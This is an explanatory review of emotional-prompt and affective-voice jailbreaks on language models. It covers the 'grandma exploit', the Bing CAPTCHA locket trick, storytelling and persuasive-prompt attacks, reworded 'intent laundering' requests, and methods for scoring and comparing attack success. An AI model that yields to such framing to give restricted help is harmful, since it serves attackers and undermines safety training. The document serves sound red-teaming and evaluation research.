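# Emotional-prompt and affective-voice attacks on language models: evidence and open questions

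## What are emotional prompts and affective-voice attacks?

Emotional prompts add emotion, such as fear, grief, anger or pleading, to a request made to a language model. In affective-voice attacks, a person or, more often, a speech synthesiser speaks the request in a frightened, sad or angry voice. Safety researchers study both because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some experiments have found that models refuse fewer of them when the requests are emotional.

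During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, using human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. Teaching a model to decline is called refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviours" for what a model learns to avoid, such as aiding a crime, writing misinformation or leaking personal details.

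A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to carry out a request it would normally refuse. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, the attacker takes a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P and fails if the model refuses. Any other response counts as unclear. A model that responds to a tearful request with sympathy and a helpline number has therefore not been jailbroken, because it has not answered P. The scheme also does not grade the quality of the answer, so a useless on-topic reply counts the same as an accurate one.

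### Three routes for emotion

The most familiar route is emotional framing, which adds feeling to the wording of a request without changing what it asks for. For example, a user might write that they are terrified or desperate.

Emotional context is emotional text that comes before a request and is unrelated to it. For example, a model might read an account of a fatal accident and then receive a harmful request in neutral language. Emotional framing can work as an argument because the user's distress seems to give a reason to help. An unrelated story gives no such reason, so any effect it has on refusals needs another explanation.

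Affective voice conveys emotion through delivery rather than wording, so two recordings can have identical words while one speaker sounds calm and the other afraid. Outside the laboratory, emotional wording and tone mostly occur together, because frightened people tend to use frightened words as well as a frightened tone. Experimenters separate them by varying one at a time. For voice, the standard method is the matched-text design, which keeps the words the same and changes only the delivery.

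### Which systems receive the voice

Any language model can receive emotional text, but whether it can receive an emotional voice depends on how the product processes speech. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes ChatGPT's older voice system as a pipeline of three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a text model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The text model had no access to tone, background noise or the number of speakers. In such a pipeline, furious and calm readings of the same sentence give the text model the same input unless the emotion causes a transcription error.

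An audio model takes sound directly as input. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network across text, vision and audio, so the pitch and pace of a voice can in principle affect what the model does, including whether it refuses a request.

Audio models have not replaced pipelines. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still offers the chained pipeline alongside two newer designs, and recommends it to developers who want to run policy checks on the text before the system replies. The newer designs are a single speech-to-speech model and a hybrid called GPT-Live, which took over ChatGPT's voice feature in July 2026. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features combined, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. GPT-Live's voice model listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model.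 According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the work passed on reflects the safety training of the model that does it. A refusal may therefore come from the voice model, which received the speaker's tone, or from the reasoning model, which received a request passed on by the voice model.

Other safeguards work on text even when the model takes audio input. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reports that OpenAI ran its moderation classifier over transcripts of both sides of GPT-4o conversations. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) write that, for GPT-Live, parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still operate on separate user and assistant turns, which a server reconstructs from partial transcripts and timing. Testing an audio model without these safeguards therefore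 does not establish how a finished product would behave.

### Prosody and synthetic speech

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, as distinct from its words. Phoneticians measure pitch as fundamental frequency, or F0, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. They measure loudness as sound intensity in decibels and speaking rate in syllables or words per second, and they usually count pauses separately. Voice quality, which is harder to define, covers whether a voice sounds breathy, creaky or tense. Its measures include small irregularities from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

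An emotion changes several features of a voice at once. Angry speech tends to be louder and higher-pitched than neutral speech, and is often faster, while sad speech tends to be quieter and slower. So if a model refuses less often when a voice is angry, loudness alone might be the cause.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks partly along these lines. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says. Acoustic attacks change how the speaker says it, through emotion, accent, age or speaking style. Signal attacks edit the finished waveform, for example by shifting its pitch or adding noise. The acoustic and signal categories overlap, since speaking rate is classed as acoustic and tempo as signal, and a listener may be unable to tell a hurried speaker from a recording played a little fast.

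Most of the test speech comes from text-to-speech synthesis, software that turns written words into audio. Feng and colleagues synthesised 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests this way. Synthesis is cheap, and it lets an experimenter produce the same sentence in many voices, which would take actors a long time. But "fear" in such an experiment is whatever a given synthesiser produces when asked for fear. OpenAI's developer guide suggests starting with synthetic speech for controlled comparisons and then moving on to human recordings. The company's own tests of GPT-Live used both prompts converted to speech and audio from users who had agreed to share it.

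### Early history

Emotional jailbreaks began as an internet joke. In April 2023, users of Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord built on OpenAI's technology, got it to give instructions for making dangerous substances and malware through what became known as the "grandma exploit" (OECD, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'*, 2023). In one exchange reproduced by Kotaku, the user asked the bot to play a dead grandmother and said they missed her.

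A second attack using a grandmother story appeared that autumn. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023) describes how a user, Denis Shiryaev, showed Microsoft's Bing Chat a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. Bing Chat recognised it and declined to read it. Shiryaev then pasted the same text into a photograph of a locket and presented it as a keepsake from a grandmother who had just died. Bing Chat offered condolences and read out the letters. The second attempt changed both the story and the picture, which no longer looked much like a CAPTCHA. Nobody tried the locket picture without the story of grief, so it is unclear which change mattered.

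The first systematic work on emotional wording studied performance on ordinary tasks, not refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, introduced EmotionPrompt, a set of 11 sentences to add after a task prompt, including one that said the task mattered to the user's career. They ran 45 tasks on six models and reported relative gains of 8% on the Instruction Induction benchmark and 115% on BIG-Bench.

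Those figures come from picking the best of the 11 sentences for each task. Averaged over all 11, with no worked examples in the prompt, mean accuracy on Instruction Induction rose from 51.65% to 51.98%, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than it had without the added sentences. The 115% figure is largely due to low starting scores. With ordinary human-written prompts, the BIG-Bench average rose from 10.16 to 11.92 even with the best sentence chosen for each task, on a scale where 100 is the level of a human expert. Claims that models respond to feeling usually trace back to EmotionPrompt, but the typical effect it reported was small. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also finds that fixed emotional prefixes usually change accuracy only a little, by amounts that vary with the task, the model and the emotion.

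Zeng and colleagues (2024) attacked language models with "persuasive adversarial prompts", which rewrite a harmful request using techniques from the study of human influence. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) count forty techniques in that work, in thirteen groups. Some of these techniques appeal to emotion, but many do not.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, played synthetic speech to the ChatGPT app on a phone and labelled the replies by hand. They used 30 forbidden questions across six areas of OpenAI's usage policy. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer) was 23.3% when the questions were asked plainly. Reading well-known text jailbreaks aloud lowered the rate to 3.3%, partly because they took 171 seconds on average to speak and the app sometimes replied during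 a pause. Putting the question in a short fictional story raised the rate to 77.8%. This attack relied on storytelling and did not manipulate emotion in the voice.

It probably did not test an audio model either. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's voice mode as end-to-end, but their paper dates from May 2024, when OpenAI had released only the model's text and image inputs. On 15 May the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out that the app still used a separate model, Whisper, to transcribe speech. The new voice mode reached its first small group of paying users on 30 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024). Shen and colleagues also played the plain questions in three synthetic voices, and the success rates matched exactly in all six areas, as one would expect if the language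 model received only a transcript.

### Emotion and its neighbours

The grandmother prompts combined grief with other devices, and much of the later research has done the same. Four of these devices are common enough that they need to be distinguished from emotion.

| Device | What it adds to a request | How it gets mixed with emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A character or fictional scene for the model | The character is someone the user mourns |
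| Authority | A claim of expertise, rank or official backing | A professional describes a distressing emergency |
| Flattery | Praise for the model | Warm praise comes with an appeal to sympathy |
| Urgency | A deadline or a scarce resource | The user sounds frightened as well as hurried |

Published classifications group these tactics differently. Giarrusso and colleagues, who annotated 1,364 adversarial conversations from a student exercise, put role-play, authority and urgency in separate categories but group emotional appeals with praise and reminders of past cooperation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a single tactic, "request framing", for fictional, urgent and emotionally charged scenarios. A high success rate for either of these mixed categories would not show how much emotion contributed. EmotionPrompt has a milder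 form of this problem, since several of its sentences urge the model to believe in its abilities or take pride in its work, which is closer to a pep talk than to fear or grief.

### Why emotion might work at all

Wei and colleagues proposed two general explanations for jailbreaks, and most later discussion starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One of their attacks includes an instruction to begin the answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so the model continues into the harmful answer. When Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content.

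The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms that its refusal training never covered. The paper's example is Base64, a scheme for encoding data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 during pretraining but had probably never been trained to refuse requests in it, and it answered encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded against the leading models of the time on all 32 requests in a curated set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing.

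Both ideas remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the reasons safeguards fail are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model can resist individually support the mismatched generalisation hypothesis.

The two explanations predict different effects of emotion. If objectives compete, a plea should work because it strengthens the pull towards helping. Emotions that call for help, such as fear and grief, should then lower refusals more than contempt does, and a distressing story unrelated to the request should have little effect. If the problem is generalisation, refusals should weaken as the input gets further from the examples used in refusal training. Li, Han and colleagues note that such training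 often uses short, single-turn conversations, so a long sad preamble might weaken refusals simply because it is long, and a cheerful voice or an unusual accent might weaken them as much as a frightened voice.

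## How are these attacks tested and scored?

To test an emotional jailbreak, an experimenter usually chooses a set of harmful requests, makes emotional versions of them, sends the plain and emotional versions to a model, scores the answers, and compares the scores. Any of these steps can produce a difference that has nothing to do with emotion. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier jailbreak research and judged that results from different papers were essentially incomparable.

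### Choosing the requests

Experimenters usually take their seed requests from a published benchmark, often AdvBench, which comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions (later researchers count 520) on themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. Jailbreak studies generally use the instructions. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, turned 50 of them into speech to test audio models.

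The instructions are short, and many name the crime outright or add that the user wants to avoid getting caught, which real criminals would rarely write. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that models may be reacting to these alarming words more than to the harm in the request. When they reworded the instructions to remove the words but keep the harmful aim, the mean attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Their rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so removing the alarming words may not explain the whole rise. But an emotional version that also softens a blunt phrase could get more answers because of the softer wording, not the emotion.

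AdvBench is also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of its 520 instructions were near-identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. A model that refuses one instruction will probably refuse a near-identical one, so the benchmark provides much less evidence than 520 distinct instructions would.

Two later benchmarks address some of these problems. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only, and 100 of those include a background passage that makes the request more specific. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, so that common topics such as fraud do not dominate the average. Xie and colleagues point out that every AdvBench instruction is a command, and they reworded their own requests in 20 ways to see how much style matters. Technical vocabulary raised compliance in all eight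 models tested, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Turning commands into questions lowered it in most of them, by up to 13 points. Neither change adds emotion, so an emotional version that also turns a command into a question needs to be compared with a neutral question.

Seed requests can also be too mild. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from another jailbreak study and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, so a model that answers the other nine has not necessarily failed.

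### Making the versions and querying the model

For text, the experimenter or another language model adds emotion to each seed request. Someone then has to check that the rewrite still asks for the same thing, because dropping a detail may make the question vaguer and less harmful. For speech, a synthesiser reads the same sentence in several voices. Each version goes to the model in a new conversation so earlier refusals do not influence later answers.

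Models normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the most probable token. Xie and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in.

Small technical choices can affect results as much as wording does. Chat models are designed to receive hidden markers around the user's message, and when Xie and colleagues left these out, compliance rose by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models. A comparison is fair only if such settings are the same in every condition.

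### Phrase matching

The oldest way to score answers is to search them for standard refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The share of answers without such a phrase is the non-refusal rate. Phrase matching takes very little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it counts a confused or irrelevant reply that contains no listed phrase as a successful attack.

Scoring by phrase list also depends on models refusing in predictable words, and those words have changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the 3,200 results by whether the model complied, what reason it gave for refusing, and how it worded the refusal. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, more than 90% of refusals included an apology. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. One refusal from Claude Opus 4.6 opens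 with "I'm not going to help with this", which contains neither an apology nor "I cannot". A phrase list written for the older models could count many such refusals as jailbreaks and make newer models look less safe than they are.

Longer lists of refusal phrases help, but some refusals contain no such phrase. About 10% of the refusals that Li and colleagues classified were implicit, meaning a reader had to infer them or rely on an indirect sign of reluctance. In another 2% of all cases, an error message indicated that the provider's safety filter had blocked the request. A phrase matcher could count that message as an answer.

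Emotional prompts may also change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Li and colleagues found the most apologies and expressions of empathy in refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm. If a distressed user similarly gets a gentler refusal, phrase matching may record a change in tone as a change in safety. The model could appear more or less safe than it is, depending on whether the list of refusal phrases includes the gentler wording.

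Phrase matching can also miss harmful answers. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, examined harmful responses from models that write out their reasoning before answering. About 80% of these responses included a phrase from a refusal list, often a remark that the request was illegal or unethical, before providing the harmful content. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens a model may generate could also shift a phrase-matched success rate by up to 30%.

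### Judge models

Most researchers now use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that the judge finds both compliant and harmful. Researchers studying speaker emotion have used this measure alongside the non-refusal rate, and the two can differ widely.

Studies define a successful attack differently. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the harmful task, even malicious code that does not run, to separate whether a model complies from how capable it is. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measure how much useful harmful information an answer contains. They found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, and that earlier evaluators overstated success by giving credit for poor answers. Peng and colleagues have GPT-4o give a score from 1 to 5 and count 4 or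 above as a success. *JailMeter* (2026) describes criteria across the field as highly inconsistent. An emotional prompt that produces a warm but vague answer could count as a success under one standard but not another.

Researchers check a judge by comparing it with human labels. Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are refusals, because two raters who call nearly everything a refusal will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this:

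κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a judge model each label 10 of 100 answers harmful, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each answer, then makes the same correction. If three raters split two to one on an answer, one of the three pairs agrees. Three judge models can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a bias.

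On SORRY-Bench answers, Xie and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.37 between phrase matching and human labels. Kappa was 0.79 for GPT-4o, about 0.81 for several smaller models that they fine-tuned on human labels, and 0.53 for the HarmBench classifier. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which used different attacks and models, reported 0.64 for the HarmBench classifier in one setting and 0.80 in another. A good kappa in one study therefore does not guarantee a good one on a new kind of prompt, and few judges have been checked on answers to emotional prompts.

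A single automated judge often labels answers harmful that people consider safe. Yang compared three such judges with human labels on 1,440 answers. Individually, they caught nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged many safe ones. Counting an answer as harmful only when all three agreed removed almost all the false alarms.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. A simpler judge from JailbreakBench matched human labels 85.5% of the time on a set of 330 answers with no outright refusals. However, people had labelled only 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every answer a failure would have matched them 78% of the time. About a third of the answers that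 the JailbreakBench judge called successful were failures according to the human labels.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 5% for both plain and emotional requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other answers to plain requests but 12% of those to emotional ones, the measured rates are about 9% and 16%. Emotion then appears to raise harmful answers by seven points although it has done nothing.

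A sympathetic reply that repeats the user's request before declining might cause this kind of error. Experimenters can reduce the risk by giving the judge only the seed request and the answer, so that it never reads the emotional wording. They can also have people label a sample from each condition without knowing the condition, and report the judge's errors separately for each one.

### Counting the best of several attempts

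Many studies try each seed request in several versions and count the request as a success if any version works. This is called best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of attempts. It raises success rates even if the differences between versions have no effect.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

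1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 4% chance of answering a harmful request on each independent attempt, however the request is worded. If a request is tried in six emotional styles, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (the best-of-6 rate) is 1 − 0.96^6, or about 22%. With eleven styles it is about 36%. That is nine times the 4% rate for a single plain request, but the increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, not from emotion.

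Attempts are rarely independent. If a model always answers 4% of the seed requests and never answers the rest, the best-of-11 rate is still 4%. Most real cases fall between this extreme and full independence. Feng and colleagues reported a 7.1% success rate for plain harmful speech across ten audio models. The rate rose to 45.8% when they made 20 recordings of each request, varying features such as language, accent, emotion and speaking rate, and counted a request as a success if any recording worked. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 7.1% chance of success, would have given about 77%. The shortfall suggests that some requests, or some models, had almost no chance of producing a harmful answer.

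The rise from 7.1% to 45.8% does not show how much the voices contributed, because the plain speech had only one attempt and the varied voices had 20. Feng and colleagues also made 20 attempts in which they edited the finished recording instead, and these reached 22.3%. This is a closer comparison, but the varied voices included translations into other languages, so their higher score cannot be attributed to emotion alone.

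Some rankings of attacks are hard to interpret because the attacks had different numbers of attempts. For text attacks, Peng and colleagues reported an average success rate of 95.2% for Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts, against 45.3% for a well-known role-play attack. However, the persuasive prompts had 40 attempts per request and the role-play attack had one. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 95% over 40 attempts.

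A fair control gives the plain request the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. If the model always picks the most probable token, repeating a request produces the same answer, so the control has to use that many neutral rewordings or recordings instead.

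### Comparing the same request in two conditions

Models are much more likely to answer some seed requests than others. Comparing each request with its own emotional version removes this variation. McNemar's test is the standard test for such pairs when each outcome is yes or no. The following figures are an invented example with 200 seed requests and one attempt per condition.

| | Emotional version: harmful answer | Emotional version: no harmful answer | Total |
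|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version: harmful answer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Plain version: no harmful answer | 14 | 178 | 192 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 requests whose outcomes differed between conditions, because the other 184 don't show which version is more effective. If emotion had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. In this table, 14 requests produced harm only in the emotional version and two only in the plain one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (exact p = 0.004). How much a study can detect therefore depends more on the number of requests whose outcomes change than on the total number tested.

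Researchers can describe the size of this effect in several ways. The attack success rate rose from 4% to 10%, an absolute increase of six percentage points and a relative increase of 150%. The odds of a harmful answer (harmful answers divided by the rest) rose from 8/192 to 20/180, an odds ratio of about 2.7. Some analysts instead use the odds ratio for matched pairs, which is 14/2, or 7. All these figures are correct, but "seven times the odds" sounds more alarming than "six more harmful answers per hundred requests".

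Relative increases look largest when the starting rate is low. A rise from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the rate but adds only three harmful answers in 200, and a judge that labels slightly too many answers as harmful could produce that many by mistake. Reporting both rates, with a confidence interval for the difference, lets readers see how large the increase is and how uncertain.

### Counting independent tests

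An experimenter who tests six emotions on ten models makes 60 comparisons with the plain versions of the prompts. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about three will look significant by chance even if emotion has no effect. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 60 comparisons the threshold becomes about 0.0008, and the result in the invented table would no longer pass. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, which suits an exploratory study. None of them works properly if the experimenter runs 60 comparisons and reports only the best ten.

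A large number of queries can also give a false impression of certainty. Suppose an experimenter pairs each of five sad stories with each of 200 seed requests and sends every combination to four models. The resulting 4,000 queries still test only five stories. If one story mentions a laboratory, or is twice as long as the others, that may affect all 800 of its queries in the same way. Statisticians call a group of queries linked like this a cluster.

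By a standard approximation, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. With five stories, 800 answers per story and a correlation of only 0.02, the divisor is about 17, so 4,000 queries carry about as much information as 235 independent ones. Adding more seed requests barely helps, because with only five stories the effective sample size cannot exceed 250 at that correlation.

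In speech experiments, thousands of recordings from two synthetic speakers can show how a model responds to those speakers, but not how it responds to fearful speech in general. Recordings from one speaker form a cluster of related samples, as do near-duplicate seed requests and repeated answers to the same request.

An ordinary McNemar's test on all 4,000 queries would ignore this grouping. Researchers can account for it with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between stories, speakers and requests. They can also resample whole stories when they calculate confidence intervals. Five stories are too few to estimate variation between stories reliably with either method, so an experiment with 50 stories and 20 seed requests is usually more informative about emotion than one with five stories and 200 requests.

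## Does emotional wording get text models to answer harmful requests?

The most direct test of emotional framing is Panda and Rai's *Say It Differently* (2025). They reworded harmful requests in 11 styles, sent them to 16 language models, and reported that the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points. Fearful, curious and compassionate wording worked best, and hostile wording worked poorly. However, the 57-point figure appears to compare one attempt at each plain request with 11 attempts at its reworded versions. Individually, most styles produced fewer harmful answers than the plain requests did.

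### Eleven styles and sixteen models

Panda and Rai drew 200 requests from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail (a set built to test refusals in several languages) and 156 from JailbreakHub (which draws on jailbreak prompts people shared online). The styles they tested were angry, threatening, scolding, passive-aggressive, pleading, fearful, sad, compassionate, curious, flattering and polite. Curiosity and politeness carry little feeling, and flattery is a separate device, so not all of these styles are emotional framing.

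They styled each request in two ways. For the templates, they wrote one fixed wording per style and inserted the original request unchanged. For the rewrites, they had GPT-4.1 reword the whole request in each style while keeping its meaning. The models answered at temperature 0, and GPT-4.1 labelled every answer ethical or unethical.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 16 models. The last column averages the eleven rates that Panda and Rai give in a separate breakdown by style.

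| Request set | Plain | Templates | Rewrites | Average single style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 19.8% | 28.8% | 4.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 45.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |

Templates and rewrites both drew harmful answers more often than the plain requests did for every model on every set, but the size of the increase varied widely. The 57-point increase was for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 14 of the 200 HarmBench requests in plain form and to 129 after rewriting. On the same requests, Qwen2.5 72B's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 7%, and GPT-4o mini's from 9% to 28%. Grok 4's rate doubled on HarmBench but hardly changed on JailbreakHub (9.0% to 9.6%).

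Panda and Rai say the weakness persists as models get larger. Llama 3.3 70B's 63% rate on the HarmBench rewrites supports this claim, but in the Qwen2.5 family the rate fell from 74% in the smallest model to 7% in the largest.

### Where the 57 points come from

Panda and Rai define the attack success rate as the number of unethical responses divided by the number of prompts. They do not state how they combined eleven styles into one figure per model, but judging by their numbers, they almost certainly counted each seed request once.

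Every HarmBench rate in the comparison of models is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that each is out of 200 requests. If the rates were out of all 2,200 styled answers, the possible values would be about 0.05 percentage points apart, and 32 such rates would almost never all be multiples of 0.5%.

The averages are also inconsistent. Each model presumably answered the same number of requests in each style, so averaging by model or by style should give the same result. On HarmBench, the averages by model are 19.8% for templates and 36.1% for rewrites, but the average by style is 7.4%. Panda and Rai do not specify whether the style breakdown covers templates, rewrites or both, but any combination would average at least 19.8%.

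The most likely explanation is best-of-11 scoring, where success in any one style is enough. This is consistent with Panda and Rai's statement that large increases show "at least one linguistic style" gets through. They may instead have reported each model's most successful style, but that would also compare the best of 11 results with a single plain one.

Best-of-k scoring could produce most of the increase even if emotional wording had no effect. If each style succeeded 7.4% of the time and the styles were independent, the best-of-11 rate would be about 57%. If the same few requests succeeded in every style, it would stay near 7%. The reported 36.1% lies between these rates. Eleven neutral rewordings that each worked as often as the plain request could score between 10% and 70%, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Panda and Rai did not test eleven neutral rewordings, so their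 headline comparison cannot separate the effect of style from that of extra attempts.

### Results for single styles

The breakdown by style gives a fairer comparison with the plain request, because each style gets one attempt per seed request, or two if the breakdown pools templates and rewrites.

| Style | HarmBench | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% |
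| Compassionate | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| **Plain request** | **10.4%** | **4.9%** |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Pleading | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Fearful wording raised the success rate on HarmBench by about three points, and curious wording raised it slightly more. On JailbreakHub, every style succeeded between 9.7% and 12.8% of the time, far below the original requests' 32.1%. Perhaps the original requests already contained wording that helped them succeed, and restyling removed it.

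Panda and Rai also report how often a style succeeded where the plain request had failed. For fear on HarmBench, this happened with 9.7% of requests, and another 3.5% succeeded in both forms. Since 10.4% of the plain requests succeeded, about 7% must have worked in plain form but failed in the fearful version. Fear therefore changed which requests succeeded much more than it changed the overall success rate, which rose by about three points.

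The ranking only partly fits the idea that a plea works by strengthening a model's tendency to help. Hostile styles did worst, as that idea predicts. But pleading, the most explicit appeal for help of the eleven styles, succeeded less than half as often as plain wording on HarmBench, and curiosity, which expresses no distress, ranked first.

### What the rewrites changed besides tone

GPT-4.1 had instructions to preserve the meaning of each request, but the one request that Panda and Rai print in all eleven styles shows how hard that is. The plain version is in the first person and asks for a list. The user is still the person who would carry out the harm in the pleading rewrite, but not in the fearful, curious and compassionate ones. The three most successful styles may owe some of their success to sounding more hypothetical, though one example is weak evidence and some of the weaker styles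 also drop the first person.

Rewording a request can greatly change how often models refuse it, even when no emotion is involved. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes controlled edits to 116 requests for help with research misconduct, tested on eight models. Turning a request for action into a question about whether the action was acceptable raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Spelling out the facts that the user wanted to conceal raised it by 16 percentage points, and stating the user's motive raised it by 8. The models recognised at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct, so a failure to recognise misconduct does not fully explain why they helped.

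A stated purpose can matter just as much. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models will write misleading arguments, using 80 claims and seven framings. When the user presented the task as coaching, refusals fell almost to zero in all four models tested. The average refusal rate varied only between 19% and 30% depending on the claim. A frightened user who asks "what if someone did this?" may seem to want protection, and that apparent purpose could lower refusals even if the fear had no effect.

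The templates keep the request intact, but each style has only one template, so the templated result for fear comes from a single fearful passage. Some templates also mix persuasive devices. The compassionate one adds an argument to its tone by reminding the model that its purpose is to help people.

Panda and Rai checked their judge model, GPT-4.1, only on answers to plain HarmBench requests. Two people labelled 400 answers from GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+ and agreed closely (kappa of 0.94), and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 92.5% of the time. This check would not reveal whether GPT-4.1 makes more mistakes on answers to frightened or grieving users. Under the judge's instructions, offensive or biased content also counts as unethical, so a rude reply to an angry prompt could count as a successful attack.

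### Adding one sentence to an unchanged request

An experimenter can avoid most of the rewriting problems by leaving the request unchanged and adding one sentence before it. A programmer tried this in an informal test with the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and six open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The nine opening sentences used guilt, a threat, urgency, scarcity, flattery, an offer of a favour, a memory of a grandmother, a call for expert rigour, and advice to take a deep breath. The programmer ran each condition 16 times.

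Only the expert sentence, which has no emotional content, reliably raised compliance after a correction for multiple tests. The guilt sentence lowered median compliance by 14% to 41% relative to the plain requests, depending on the model family. The grandmother sentence lowered it by 25% to 34%.

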